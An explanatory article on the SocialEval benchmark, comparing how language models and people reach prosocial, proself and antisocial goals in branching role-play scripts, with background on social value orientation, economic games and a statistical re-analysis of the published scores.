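# How language models and people behave in prosocial, proself and antisocial social scenarios

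## The three kinds of social setting and how behaviour in them is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have them play characters in social scenes to simulate human behaviour and to train people for difficult conversations. How far these simulations can be trusted depends on whether models behave as people do, which depends partly on the character's goal. Both people and models tend to reach goals that benefit others more often than selfish or harmful ones, but the gap is larger for models. The main evidence comes from *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. It uses 153 branching scripts, written by screenwriters, in which a person or a model plays the main character and chooses lines of dialogue to pursue an assigned goal.

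A scene with two colleagues, Mara and Tom, and one promotion can be prosocial, proself or antisocial, depending on who gains and who loses if Mara, the main character, achieves her goal. In a prosocial version, Mara isn't applying, and her goal is to get Tom through the interview. In a proself version, she wants the post herself and can have it only if Tom doesn't get it. In an antisocial version, she isn't eligible and gains nothing either way, but her goal is to talk Tom out of applying. The office, the people and much of what Mara could plausibly say are the same in all three versions.

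### The grid of settings

Chen and colleagues describe each setting by a pair of numbers, (self-interest, altruism). Self-interest is 1 when the character strongly pursues personal gain, 0 when the character balances personal gain against the interests of others, and −1 when the character sacrifices personal gain. Altruism is 1 when the character puts others' interests first, 0 for a balance again, and −1 when the character neglects them. Three values on two scales give nine cells, and the promotion can be made to fit all of them:

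| Pair | Cell | Group in SocialEval | Mara's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Cooperation | Prosocial | Persuade the boss to create a second post, so that both move up |
| (1, 0) | Negotiation | Prosocial | Bargain for the best raise she can get, leaving Tom's prospects as they are |
| (0, 1) | Assistance | Prosocial | Coach Tom for his interview |
| (−1, 1) | Altruism | Prosocial | Give up her own application so that Tom gets the post |
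| (1, −1) | Competition | Proself | Win the post at Tom's expense |
| (0, −1) | Induction | Antisocial | Talk Tom out of applying, with nothing in it for her |
| (−1, −1) | Conflict | Antisocial | Pursue a feud that ruins both their chances |
| (0, 0) | Chitchat | Left out | Gossip about the vacancy over lunch |
| (−1, 0) | Withdrawal | Left out | Drop her application, to nobody's benefit |

Chen and colleagues left out chitchat because it has no clear social goal, and withdrawal because it is rare in real life. (A note to their definitions lists the second excluded pair as (0, −1), which appears to be an error, since that pair is induction, which they kept.) Of the seven remaining cells, four are prosocial, two are antisocial, and only one, competition, is proself.

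The −1 on the altruism scale also covers two different motives, not caring whether Tom loses and wanting him to lose. Chen and colleagues define it as neglecting others' interests, but in their description of competition the character harms them. An older line of research in psychology separates the two motives.

### Social value orientation

That research concerns social value orientation (SVO), the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, Otten and colleagues, 1997) measured it with choices like the following. You can take 480 points and give a stranger 80, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 480. Someone with an individualistic orientation takes the 540 because it is the most they can get. A prosocial person takes the even split, which has the highest total (960) and no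 gap between the two people. A competitor wants the biggest lead over the stranger, so they choose the 480/80 option, which gives them a 400-point lead but 60 fewer points than the individualistic option.

Griesinger and Livingston, in *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games* (1973), represented a person's social orientation as the angle of a direction on a plane. The horizontal axis shows the outcome for oneself, and the vertical axis shows the outcome for the other. For a person who acts as if maximising a × (own outcome) + b × (other's outcome), the angle depends on the ratio of b to a. All possible directions form a ring.

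MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, show the ring with its eight usual labels, one every 45 degrees. Individualistic is at 0°, prosocial at 45°, altruistic at 90°, martyr at 135° and masochistic at 180°. Competitive is at −45°, sadistic at −90° and sadomasochistic at −135°. SocialEval's cells fall on the same eight directions, except for chitchat, which is at the centre and has no direction. Some of the names differ. SocialEval's assistance matches the ring's altruistic direction, and its altruism, where the character accepts a loss so that the other gains, matches martyr. Induction falls on sadistic and conflict on sadomasochistic, which gives some idea of how far the antisocial scripts are from ordinary behaviour.

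A common way to find a person's angle is the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. It has six main items. Each one offers a range of splits between oneself and another person, for instance from 100 for self and 50 for the other at one end to 50 and 100 at the other end. The score uses the average amounts over the six items:

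SVO angle = arctan [ (average given to other − 50) / (average kept for self − 50) ]

Subtracting 50 puts the origin at the centre of the circle from which the options come. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible averages 70 for self and 86.7 for the other, which gives an angle of 61.39°. A consistent individualist can score anywhere between −7.82° and 7.82°, because one item pays the chooser 85 whichever option they pick, so an individualist has no reason to prefer one option over another. A consistent competitor scores −16.26°.

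Murphy and colleagues set the cut-offs halfway between neighbouring ideal types. A person counts as altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°. The 22.45° boundary, for example, is the midpoint between 7.82°, the highest angle for an ideal individualist, and 37.09°, the lowest for someone who consistently maximises the joint total.

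Most people score as prosocial or individualistic. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, analysed answers from 8,021 people, mainly students, in 31 countries and regions. The slider measure classified 55.8% of them as prosocial, 41.6% as individualistic and 2.7% as competitive. Such tasks rarely classify anyone as altruistic.

The figure for competitors may be unreliable, though. When the same people answered nine three-way choices of the 480/540 kind, 13.7% of those who could be classified were competitors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to the slider's items, because only two of the six let a competitor choose differently from an individualist. People can show a motive only if the situation lets them act on it, and the same must hold for a language model choosing from a set of lines.

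Researchers have since given the slider measure to models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma* (2026) applies the formula and cut-offs unchanged, and a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that models mostly show prosocial tendencies on SVO tests. These results show how models handle mild trade-offs between self and other. They reveal little about harmful behaviour, because slider scores only run from −16.26° to 61.39°, a range that excludes the directions corresponding to induction and conflict.

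The two schemes disagree most seriously about the pair (1, 0), which means pursuing one's own gain while giving the other's outcome no weight. The SVO literature defines an individualist this way, and researchers routinely group individualists with competitors as "proself". Chen and colleagues call the same pair negotiation and classify it as prosocial, even though they describe its characters as people who "prioritize their own interests". Their choice is defensible because they read the 0 as balance, and a negotiator who needs the other side's agreement has to respect its interests to some degree. Still, it puts the most common form of human self-interest, which accounts for about two people in five on the slider measure, in SocialEval's prosocial group and leaves only the rare competitive kind under "proself". Readers who apply the psychologists' meaning of "proself" to SocialEval's scores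 will misread them, and the classification also affects the size of the measured gap between the groups.

### Setting, choice, disposition and skill

Participants in an SVO test aren't given a goal, so the choices that place them on the ring are evidence of what they want. In SocialEval, the script sets the goal, so a position on the grid describes the task. A gentle person assigned the role of a saboteur may still play it very well.

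It helps to distinguish settings, choices, dispositions and skill. A *setting* is prosocial because of the goal written into it, regardless of who plays. A *choice* is prosocial when it favours or helps someone else, and players can make such choices in any setting. A prosocial *disposition* is a tendency to make such choices across many situations. *Skill* is the ability to find moves that reach the assigned goal, whether or not those moves are kind. MacCoun and Polcz prefer to name strategies, such as "MaxJoint" for maximising the joint total, because they think "prosocial" has too many meanings when used to describe a trait.

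Suppose a model plays Mara in the proself version. When the boss asks about last year's big project, the model picks the line in which Mara generously credits Tom with most of the work, and Tom gets the promotion. The model made a prosocial choice in a proself setting and failed. A disposition toward kindness may have overridden the goal, or the model may have wrongly judged that modesty would impress the boss, which would be a lack of skill. The score doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

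The *prosocial advantage* is how much higher a player's goal achievement rate is in prosocial settings than in proself and antisocial ones. The goal achievement rate is the share of scripts that end with the main character's goal met. The *prosocial lean* is a tendency to choose the kinder option even when another option would serve the assigned goal better. A lean would produce an advantage, but so might proself and antisocial scripts that are harder to win.

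Even disposition and choice, which sound nearly the same, are only weakly related. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider measure and then play one anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma for a chance at real money. People with higher angles cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.239, so the angle accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in their choices. The angle itself is very stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between measurements taken a week apart. The link to choice is weak partly because a choice in a game also depends on what the player expects the other player to do. Van Lange and colleagues note that prosocial people tend to cooperate unless others fail to reciprocate.

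### The economic games

The prisoner's dilemma is one of four games that researchers have borrowed from economics to compare models with people. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. MacCoun and Polcz use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
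| **You defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

A player gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (12 instead of 8) or defects (4 instead of 0). If both defect, they get 4 each, but they would get 8 each if both cooperated.

SVO explains how cooperation can nonetheless make sense. According to interdependence theory, which underlies both the ring and SocialEval's grid, people respond to payoffs after adjusting them for how they value the other's outcome. If you care equally about both players' points, mutual cooperation is worth 16 to you, one-sided defection 12 and mutual defection 8, so cooperating is always better. More generally, if you give the other player's points a weight of w, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 + 8w and defecting is worth 12. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 12w and defecting is worth 4 + 4w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is greater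 than one half, so you can care less about the other player's points than your own and still do better by cooperating.

The dictator game removes the strategic element because one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. As Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) explain in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, standard economic theory predicts that the dictator keeps everything. Many people give something anyway, and an equal split is the usual social norm. The slider item that runs from 100/50 to 50/100 is in effect a dictator game.

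In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then both players get nothing. A purely self-interested recipient should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. A generous offer is therefore ambiguous, because the proposer may only be afraid of a refusal. It can also be hard to tell from payoffs alone whether a refusal is antisocial. Refusing leaves both players worse off, which looks like conflict (−1, −1) on SocialEval's grid, but Niszczota and Antoniou describe rejecting an unfair split as the social norm.

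The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Say four players have 20 tokens each and may put any number into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the other three give all they have, the free rider ends with 44 and the contributors with 24 each.

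Studies usually report the results of these games as a cooperation rate or an average amount given. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that benefits the partner or the group but lowers the player's own payoff. Both measures describe choices, so a high cooperation rate does not indicate skill. It may indicate a lack of skill if the instructions told the player to earn as much as possible.

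### Base models and post-training

"The model" can also mean either a base model or a post-trained model. Developers first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. Given the opening of a quarrel, a base model continues it in whatever way its training text makes likely, whether or not that is helpful or polite. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training, by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that people or other models prefer, or rewarding it for completing tasks correctly. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained models.

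A prosocial lean presumably comes from the pretraining text if base models already have it, and probably from post-training if it appears only afterwards. SocialEval can't separate these possibilities by itself. Most of the open models that Chen and colleagues tested have "Instruct" or "Chat" in their names, the usual labels for post-trained versions, and they weren't compared with their base models.

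## What people and models scored in SocialEval

In SocialEval, the average person reached the assigned goal more often than any model did, in every kind of setting. The models came closest in the prosocial stories.

### How a script works

Of the 153 scripts, which Chen and colleagues call world trees, 106 are prosocial, 27 proself and 20 antisocial. The screenwriters worked from interactive videos on YouTube and the Chinese platform Bilibili. Few of those videos are about harming someone, so the two antisocial categories, induction and conflict, have only ten scripts each. A script took about 12 hours to write and cost about $40.

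Each character has a public profile, a private profile and a goal, and the other characters know only the public profile. The story unfolds in episodes of dialogue. At the end of an episode, the player chooses the main character's next line, which determines the episode that follows. An average script has 6.5 episodes and so about 5.5 choices, each between roughly two lines. The branches produce about 9.5 plot lines, and the main character achieves their goal in 1.4 of them.

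Chen and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard way of modelling step-by-step decisions. The state s is the current episode and the action a is the chosen line. A transition function gives the next episode, s′ = T(s, a), and the reward is 1 if the character has achieved the goal in that next episode and 0 if not. The reward does not depend on whether the player is kind, honest, cruel or true to the character.

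One script follows Ming Qin, who has just started middle school and whose goal is to escape bullying safely. Three bullies corner him in a toilet stall and demand his money. If the player has him say that he's calling a teacher and won't back down, the bullies feel humiliated, beat him and take the money anyway. If the player has him hand over all the money and beg them to let him go, he gets out and the story continues. Later he can turn to a teacher he trusts, ask his father to help him get away by moving, or gather friends for revenge. In the good ending, the police stop the bullying. In other endings, he answers violence with violence or escapes only by a costly move.

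The best first line in this script is neither brave nor dignified. Someone who expects bullies to back down when challenged will lose early, and that expectation has little to do with how kind the person is.

Many of the scripts are genre fiction. One main character wants to get Cinderella out of a cruel household, and a low-ranking consort at an imperial court wants the Emperor's favour. A spy has to extract information from a rival and then eliminate him. A man who can command zombies wants to survive and grow stronger "regardless of others". Unlike the three versions of Mara's promotion, the groups of scripts differ in more than their goals. Prosocial scripts average 6.3 characters and 11.6 plot lines, while antisocial scripts average 3.8 and 8.0.

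### The players

A model receives the profiles, the goal, the dialogue so far and the candidate lines, with instructions to act as the character, choose the option "most likely to achieve" the character's goal, and explain the choice. Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, Chen and colleagues shuffled the order three times and took the majority choice.

The human scores come from 20 graduate students, native speakers of Chinese and English, who each played 14 scripts. That is less than a tenth of the set, so the human averages carry considerable sampling error. Chen and colleagues also list a "best" human score of 100% for every orientation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it is the highest individual result for each orientation and nobody played many scripts of any one kind. The screenwriters wrote the scripts in Chinese. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI,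 translated them into English, and professional translators reviewed the translations and accepted 97% of them.

The main comparison covers 19 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and an appendix adds nine more. They include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before it answers.

None of these is current any more. *SOTOPIA*, a related test in which characters with private goals talk freely, gives some idea of how models have changed since then. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), GPT-4o averages 9.12 out of 10 for reaching its goals, and the much newer GPT-6 Astra averages 9.75. The newer model is rated lower for its effect on the relationship between the characters (2.17, compared with 2.68 for GPT-4o), so its higher goal rating doesn't seem to come from being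 more agreeable. These overall averages can't show whether the gap between prosocial and antisocial goals has narrowed. SocialEval's scores are best read as a record of how chatbots behaved around the start of 2025.

### Scores in the seven orientations

The table gives goal achievement rates as percentages, with the Chinese score first and the English score second. Llama-3.1-8B represents the small models. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

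| Orientation | Average human | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude-3-opus | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 60.0 / 60.0 | 57.8 / 57.1 | 58.1 / 57.5 | 41.1 / 39.5 |
| Negotiation | 60.0 / 55.0 | 54.1 / 52.7 | 53.1 / 50.5 | 34.7 / 28.4 |
| Assistance | 70.0 / 55.0 | 54.3 / 53.2 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 37.7 |
| Altruism | 70.0 / 70.0 | 52.4 / 51.0 | 51.0 / 48.7 | 35.7 / 30.3 |
| **Prosocial average** | 64.9 / 59.9 | 54.3 / 52.8 | 54.0 / 52.3 | 37.9 / 33.7 |
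| **Competition (proself)** | 55.0 / 40.0 | 32.2 / 30.8 | 31.5 / 29.8 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Induction | 65.0 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 24.6 | 27.5 / 25.3 | 11.1 / 10.4 |
| Conflict | 37.5 / 40.0 | 30.5 / 28.9 | 32.1 / 30.2 | 15.2 / 11.2 |
| **Antisocial average** | 51.3 / 50.0 | 28.0 / 26.4 | 29.7 / 27.6 | 13.0 / 10.8 |
| **All scripts** | 61.8 / 55.2 | 47.1 / 45.7 | 47.0 / 45.2 | 31.8 / 28.2 |

(The averages are the published ones, and a few differ by a fraction of a point from what the separate rows imply.)

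All 28 models have a prosocial advantage, in both languages. So do people.

The average person outscores all 28 models in each of the four prosocial orientations and the other three orientations, in both Chinese and English. Chen and colleagues head this part of their results with the statement that models show "more distinct prosociality than humans". This refers to the models' larger prosocial advantage, but it is easy to misread as a claim that models are better than people at helping.

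Models do not always do better when the goal is kinder. Altruism is the most selfless orientation, yet it is the lowest of R1's four prosocial scores and the one where R1 trails people most, by 17.6 points in Chinese and 19.0 in English. In English, R1 is closer to people in competition (9.2 points behind) than in altruism. The altruism scripts may be harder for a model to get through because they have the most branches, about 16 plot lines each.

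Self-interest alone doesn't seem to lower the models' scores much. In Chinese, R1 scores 54.1% in negotiation, which reflects an individualist orientation. That is about the same as its score in assistance, but it scores 32.2% in competition. The models' scores drop when another person has to lose, so calling the contrast "prosocial versus selfish" is rather misleading.

### Relative drops and percentage points

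The figures that Chen and colleagues publish for the gap are relative drops. The calculation is

relative drop = (prosocial score − other score) / prosocial score

For people playing competition scripts in Chinese, this gives (64.91 − 55.00) / 64.91, or 15.3%. For R1 it gives (54.33 − 32.17) / 54.33, or 40.8%. Chen and colleagues write that people do better in prosocial settings "by 15.3%", which a reader could easily take for percentage points. The gap in points is 9.9. Here are both measures:

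| | Prosocial to proself, points | Relative drop | Prosocial to antisocial, points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Chinese | 9.9 | 15.3% | 13.7 | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 22.2 | 40.8% | 26.3 | 48.4% |
| Humans, English | 19.9 | 33.2% | 9.9 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 22.0 | 41.6% | 26.4 | 50.0% |

For antisocial goals, the models' scores clearly fall more steeply than people's in both languages and on both measures. For competition, the difference depends heavily on the language. In Chinese, R1 loses more than twice as many points as people do, but in English it loses 22.0 points and people lose 19.9. R1's scores barely change between the languages, while the human competition score falls from 55% in Chinese to 40% in English. That drop is hard to interpret because each figure is based on so few human plays.

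The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. In Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B's score drops 16.7 points from prosocial to competition scripts, less than R1's 22.2. But Llama's prosocial score is much lower than R1's, so its relative drop is larger, at 44% against 41%. In the antisocial scripts, Llama's relative drop is 66%. Measured by relative drop, R1, the stronger model, is closer to people, as one would expect if skill had something to do with the gap.

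Smaller differences in individual choices can produce large differences in these scores, because errors accumulate over a script. If a story took five choices and any wrong one lost it, a player who chose correctly 90% of the time would win 59% of stories, and one who chose correctly 80% of the time would win 33%. Those rates are fairly close to R1's prosocial and antisocial scores. Some real scripts are easier to win because they have several good endings, but R1 could still have lost nearly three quarters of the antisocial scripts without choosing badly at every turn.

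### Induction and conflict

In antisocial scenarios, R1 trails people by much more in induction scripts than in conflict scripts. In Chinese, R1 meets the goal in 26.9% of induction scripts and people do so in 65.0%, a gap of 38 points. In conflict scripts, R1 scores 30.5% and people score 37.5%, a gap of 7 points. Induction therefore accounts for more than four fifths of R1's antisocial deficit in Chinese. The English gaps are less uneven, at 35 points for induction and 11 for conflict.

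People found it about as easy to steer someone into a loss (induction) as to help someone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to follow different character profiles flexibly, and say that the participants' own feedback supported this explanation. It may be right about induction, but it doesn't explain why the same people did so poorly in conflict, where the character damages both sides.

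The models show the opposite order. In Chinese, 18 of the 19 main models score higher in conflict than in induction. Avoiding hostility alone would not explain this, because Chen and colleagues define conflict by antagonistic or destructive behaviour, which should make it the harder of the two. Induction will often mean winning the other person's trust first, and the models may be poor at that kind of manipulation or more reluctant to deceive than to quarrel. With ten scripts in each orientation, a few stories could also account for the difference.

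### The separate test of interpersonal ability

Chen and colleagues also tested whether players could recognise the right line when told what it should accomplish. They took 32 abilities from a psychological inventory of social and emotional skills, including persuasion, anger management and perspective-taking, and wrote 2,493 multiple-choice questions about moments in the scripts. One question asks what Ming Qin should say to get away safely, at least for now. In the correct answer, he offers all his money and begs. The wrong answers are similar. In one he hands over the money but adds that he'll report the bullies, in another he warns them that there will be consequences, and in a third he lectures them about earning money honestly.

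Models did nearly as well as people on these questions. The average person answered 80.2% correctly in Chinese and 79.1% in English, and R1 scored 77.6% and 75.4%. R1 was about 3 points behind people, a smaller gap than in reaching goals over all scripts, where it was 15 points behind in Chinese and 9 in English. On the persuasion questions, Claude-3-opus was level with people in Chinese (83.7% against 83.0%) but 6 points behind in English.

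The ability questions state what the line has to achieve, whereas in the goal test the player has to decide that and then keep the story on course through several episodes. A model that does well on the ability questions but poorly on the goal test therefore doesn't necessarily know what to say and refuse to say it. Sometimes the two tests also require different things. The man who commands zombies has the goal of growing stronger whatever happens to others, but the ability question about him is what an ethically responsible version of him would do. A player could answer that correctly and still have no idea how to reach his goal.

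Chen and colleagues break down the ability scores only by ability. A breakdown by setting would have been more useful. The antisocial scripts supply 266 of the questions and the proself scripts 384. If models answered these questions as well as the prosocial ones, misreading the situation would be a less likely cause of their low goal scores.

SocialEval examines the errors of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in the ability test. For questions the model got wrong, the paper compares the words that received the most weight inside the network with the words that two people marked as important. The model's words tended to come from options that resembled the question in meaning, even when those options were wrong. The people focused on what made a wrong option wrong. The model's mistake looks like a plain error of judgement, which can occur without unkind lines. However, Llama-3.1-8B is one of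 the weakest models, and internal weights of this kind are only a rough guide to why a model chose an answer.

### Positive, neutral and negative lines

The most direct evidence of a prosocial lean comes from the choices themselves. Chen and colleagues labelled every candidate line as positive, neutral or negative according to the feelings, thoughts and actions it expresses. Then they picked out scripts with a single successful ending in which a model had failed and people had succeeded. Within those scripts, they kept the moments where the model and the people faced the same choice, picked lines with different labels and went on to different endings. They did this for ten models, and a selection follows, with each player's overall goal score in Chinese for comparison:

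| Player | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Goal score, all scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 38% | 32% | 30% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 34% | 27% | 47.1% |
| Claude-3-opus | 41% | 33% | 26% | 47.0% |
| o1 | 43% | 35% | 22% | 47.0% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 46% | 31% | 23% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 24% | 17% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65% | 20% | 15% | 36.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models prefer positive behaviour even when it leads to failure, and that models that choose more like people tend to reach more goals. Both conclusions fit most of the ten models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B chose positive lines far more often than people did at the moments that decided whether they won or lost.

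Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in an earlier paper, *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They built a test from real-world social situations and identified superficial friendliness as a main reason for the models' wrong answers. The correlation between models' social and academic scores was fairly low, so a model could do well on school subjects and still make this mistake.

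The preference for positive lines almost disappears in the best models. R1 chose positive lines 39% of the time and people 38%. Chen and colleagues also show how the model's and the human's choices paired up at each moment, and the totals are consistent with this. GPT-4o chose a more positive line than the human in about 68% of cases and a less positive one in 32%. For R1 the split was roughly 52 to 47, for o1 it was even, and Claude-3-opus chose the less positive line slightly more often. Yet R1, o1 and Claude-3-opus all have relative drops of 45% or more in the antisocial scripts in Chinese. A general preference for positive lines doesn't seem enough to explain those drops.

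It might still explain part of it, because the analysis pools all the settings. A model could choose lines that are too gentle in antisocial scripts and too harsh in prosocial ones, and the two errors would cancel out in the totals. The pooled figures are also weak evidence about the antisocial scripts, which are a small part of the set. Going by its Chinese scores, R1 lost about 81 of the 153 scripts, about 48 of them prosocial. Much of the evidence that models fail by being too positive may therefore come from stories in which the character was trying to do good.

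Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which people won and the model lost, so the human row describes lines on winning paths and the model rows describe lines on losing ones. The sample shows what kind of line the models chose when they lost, but not how often a positive line is a mistake, because it leaves out the scripts that a model won with positive lines. Chen and colleagues also counted the choices over all the scripts, and report that models choose more positive lines than people there as well.

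A positive line can still be unkind. If Mara wants to talk Tom out of applying for the promotion, she may do best by expressing warm concern for his health and family. An annotator could reasonably label that line positive, although its purpose is to keep him from getting the promotion. In some antisocial scripts, the pleasant line could be the effective one, and a model that avoided it might be bad at manipulation, or might detect the manipulation and avoid it.

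### Chosen lines and free replies

Chatbots normally write their own replies, so Chen and colleagues checked whether a model's choices from a list fairly represent what it would say. They stopped stories at a choice and had five models write the main character's next line, 100 times each in Chinese and in English. Three annotators judged whether each reply meant much the same as one of the listed lines.

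The models matched a line on the list in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English. Larger models matched more often. GPT-4o reached 75% in Chinese, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 57%. In about 80% of the cases with a matching line, the model also chose that line in the goal test. With about two lines on the list, random choice would agree a little under half the time.

Chen and colleagues take this as support for the multiple-choice format, but the support is limited. Multiplying the two rates shows that a model's free reply matched the line it chose only about 54% of the time in Chinese and 48% in English. In at least a third of cases, its free reply matched none of the listed options. The annotators' agreement was also only moderate, especially in English.

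The two tasks also differed. For the free replies, Chen and colleagues told the models to use one of the 32 listed abilities, keep to a given length and immerse themselves fully in the role. They ran the check only on GPT-4o and four open models, so it doesn't cover R1, o1 or Claude-3-opus. The check also averages across the settings. A model might readily choose a manipulative line someone else has written but avoid composing one, and the average would hide that difference.

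### Misjudgement or reluctance

When a model fails to reach the goal in an antisocial script, the reason is as unclear as it was for Mara's generous remark about Tom in the proself version. Suppose Mara's induction script lets her either encourage Tom to apply or tell him, with a sigh, that the last person in the post was never home for dinner. A model that chooses the encouragement may predict that Tom will trust Mara more and ask her advice later, or it may identify the discouraging remark as the effective one and still avoid it.

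The wording of the instructions slightly favours misjudgement as the explanation. The model has to name the option most likely to achieve the goal, which is closer to making a prediction than to doing harm. It could predict that the sigh would work without trying to discourage Tom. But the model also has to act as Mara, and one that strongly tends to avoid harmful lines might avoid them here too, even though nobody gets hurt.

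The explanations that the models wrote alongside their choices might show why they chose as they did. One model might write that praise will make Tom overconfident and spoil his application, and another that it would be wrong to mislead a colleague. Chen and colleagues publish no analysis of these explanations. Even reading them might not reveal the reason for a choice, because a model that was reluctant to mislead Tom could still describe the honest line as more effective.

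## The view that the test itself produces much of the difference

Part of the models' steeper fall may come from SocialEval itself. Chen and colleagues count self-interested bargaining as prosocial, had only 20 human players, and compare stories that differ in length and branching. Models may also fail in hostile stories because the stories are harder to plan through, not because the models avoid the goal. The figures below come from simple arithmetic on the published scores and give a rough check on each possibility, but they do not appear in the paper.

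### Moving negotiation to the proself group

In the psychologists' sense of the word, SocialEval's negotiation is proself. If the 29 negotiation scripts join the 27 competition scripts, 77 scripts remain in the prosocial group. Weighting each orientation by its number of scripts gives DeepSeek-R1 these scores in Chinese:

prosocial = (25 × 57.83 + 26 × 54.28 + 26 × 52.41) / 77 = 54.8%

proself = (29 × 54.05 + 27 × 32.17) / 56 = 43.5%

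R1's relative drop is then 20.6%, about half the published figure. The same recalculation for people and for English gives:

| | Published drop to proself | Recalculated drop | Recalculated gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Chinese | 15.3% | 13.7% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 40.8% | 20.6% | 11.3 |
| Humans, English | 33.2% | 22.6% | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 41.6% | 21.5% | 11.5 |

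The contrast between R1 and people disappears in English. In Chinese, R1 still falls more than people do, but only by about two points.

The 43.5% average in this recalculation hides the gap between R1's scores in negotiation (54%) and competition (32%). Leaving negotiation out of both groups might be fairer. R1's drop from the remaining prosocial scripts to competition is then 41% in Chinese and 43% in English, compared with 18% and 35% for people. The difference between R1 and people therefore reappears in Chinese but is modest in English.

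The published "proself" result is therefore a result about competition alone, and it rests on 27 scripts.

The antisocial result barely depends on how negotiation is classified. With negotiation reclassified, R1's recalculated drop to the antisocial scripts is 49% in Chinese and 51% in English, compared with 23% and 19% for humans.

### Twenty human players

With 20 students playing 14 scripts each, there are 280 plays per language. If the students spread their plays evenly over the seven orientations, each human score comes from 40 plays. Every published human score for a single orientation is a multiple of 2.5%, or one play in 40, which fits an even spread.

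Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate, which is roughly how far luck alone tends to move it:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

Here p is the success rate and N is the number of attempts. For people in competition scripts in Chinese, p is 0.55 and N is 40, so the standard error is 7.9 percentage points. For the prosocial average, N is 160 and the standard error is 3.8 points. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 8.7 points here. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

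| Human gap (recalculated errors) | Gap, points | Standard error | Rough 95% range | R1's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial to competition, Chinese | 9.9 | 8.7 | −7 to 27 | 22.2 |
| Prosocial to competition, English | 19.9 | 8.7 | 3 to 37 | 22.0 |
| Prosocial to antisocial, Chinese | 13.7 | 6.7 | 0 to 27 | 26.3 |
| Prosocial to antisocial, English | 9.9 | 6.8 | −3 to 23 | 26.4 |

In three of the four rows, R1's gap lies inside the human range, so people's scores may fall as far as R1's do, at least in percentage points. Two of the ranges also include zero, so people may have no prosocial advantage in those cases.

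The true ranges are probably wider. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known answers and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. With smaller samples, they did so even less often. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but here the same students played several scripts each, and the 40 plays of induction share just ten stories.

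For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. By that method, the human competition score could be anywhere from 40% to 69% in Chinese and from 26% to 55% in English. These ranges overlap a lot, so the lower human score in English may be due to chance, and so may the finding that models and people differ in competition mainly in Chinese.

On induction, however, the gap is too large for the small number of human players to explain. The Wilson range for people is 50% to 78% in Chinese and 45% to 74% in English, while none of the 28 models scores above 29% in either language.

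The small number of stories is harder to fix. Each antisocial orientation has only ten scripts, and playing them more times wouldn't show whether other stories of that kind give the same result. If a model played each of the ten scripts once, its score would be a multiple of 10%, yet R1 has 26.85% in induction. Chen and colleagues must have averaged over something, perhaps repeated runs, but they don't explain what.

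As a rough calculation, suppose the difference between people and R1 had a standard deviation of 50 points across induction scripts, which is a lot. With ten scripts, the standard error would be 50/√10, or about 16 points, and the 38-point gap in Chinese would be 2.4 times that. The gap is probably real for stories like these, but with so few of them its size is very uncertain.

### What guessing would achieve

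Some stories are easier to win by luck. Dividing the average number of successful endings by the average number of plot lines gives a crude chance level for each group, on the assumption that a guesser is equally likely to end up on any plot line:

| Chinese scores | Prosocial | Competition | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (recalculated) | 12.5% | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
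| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
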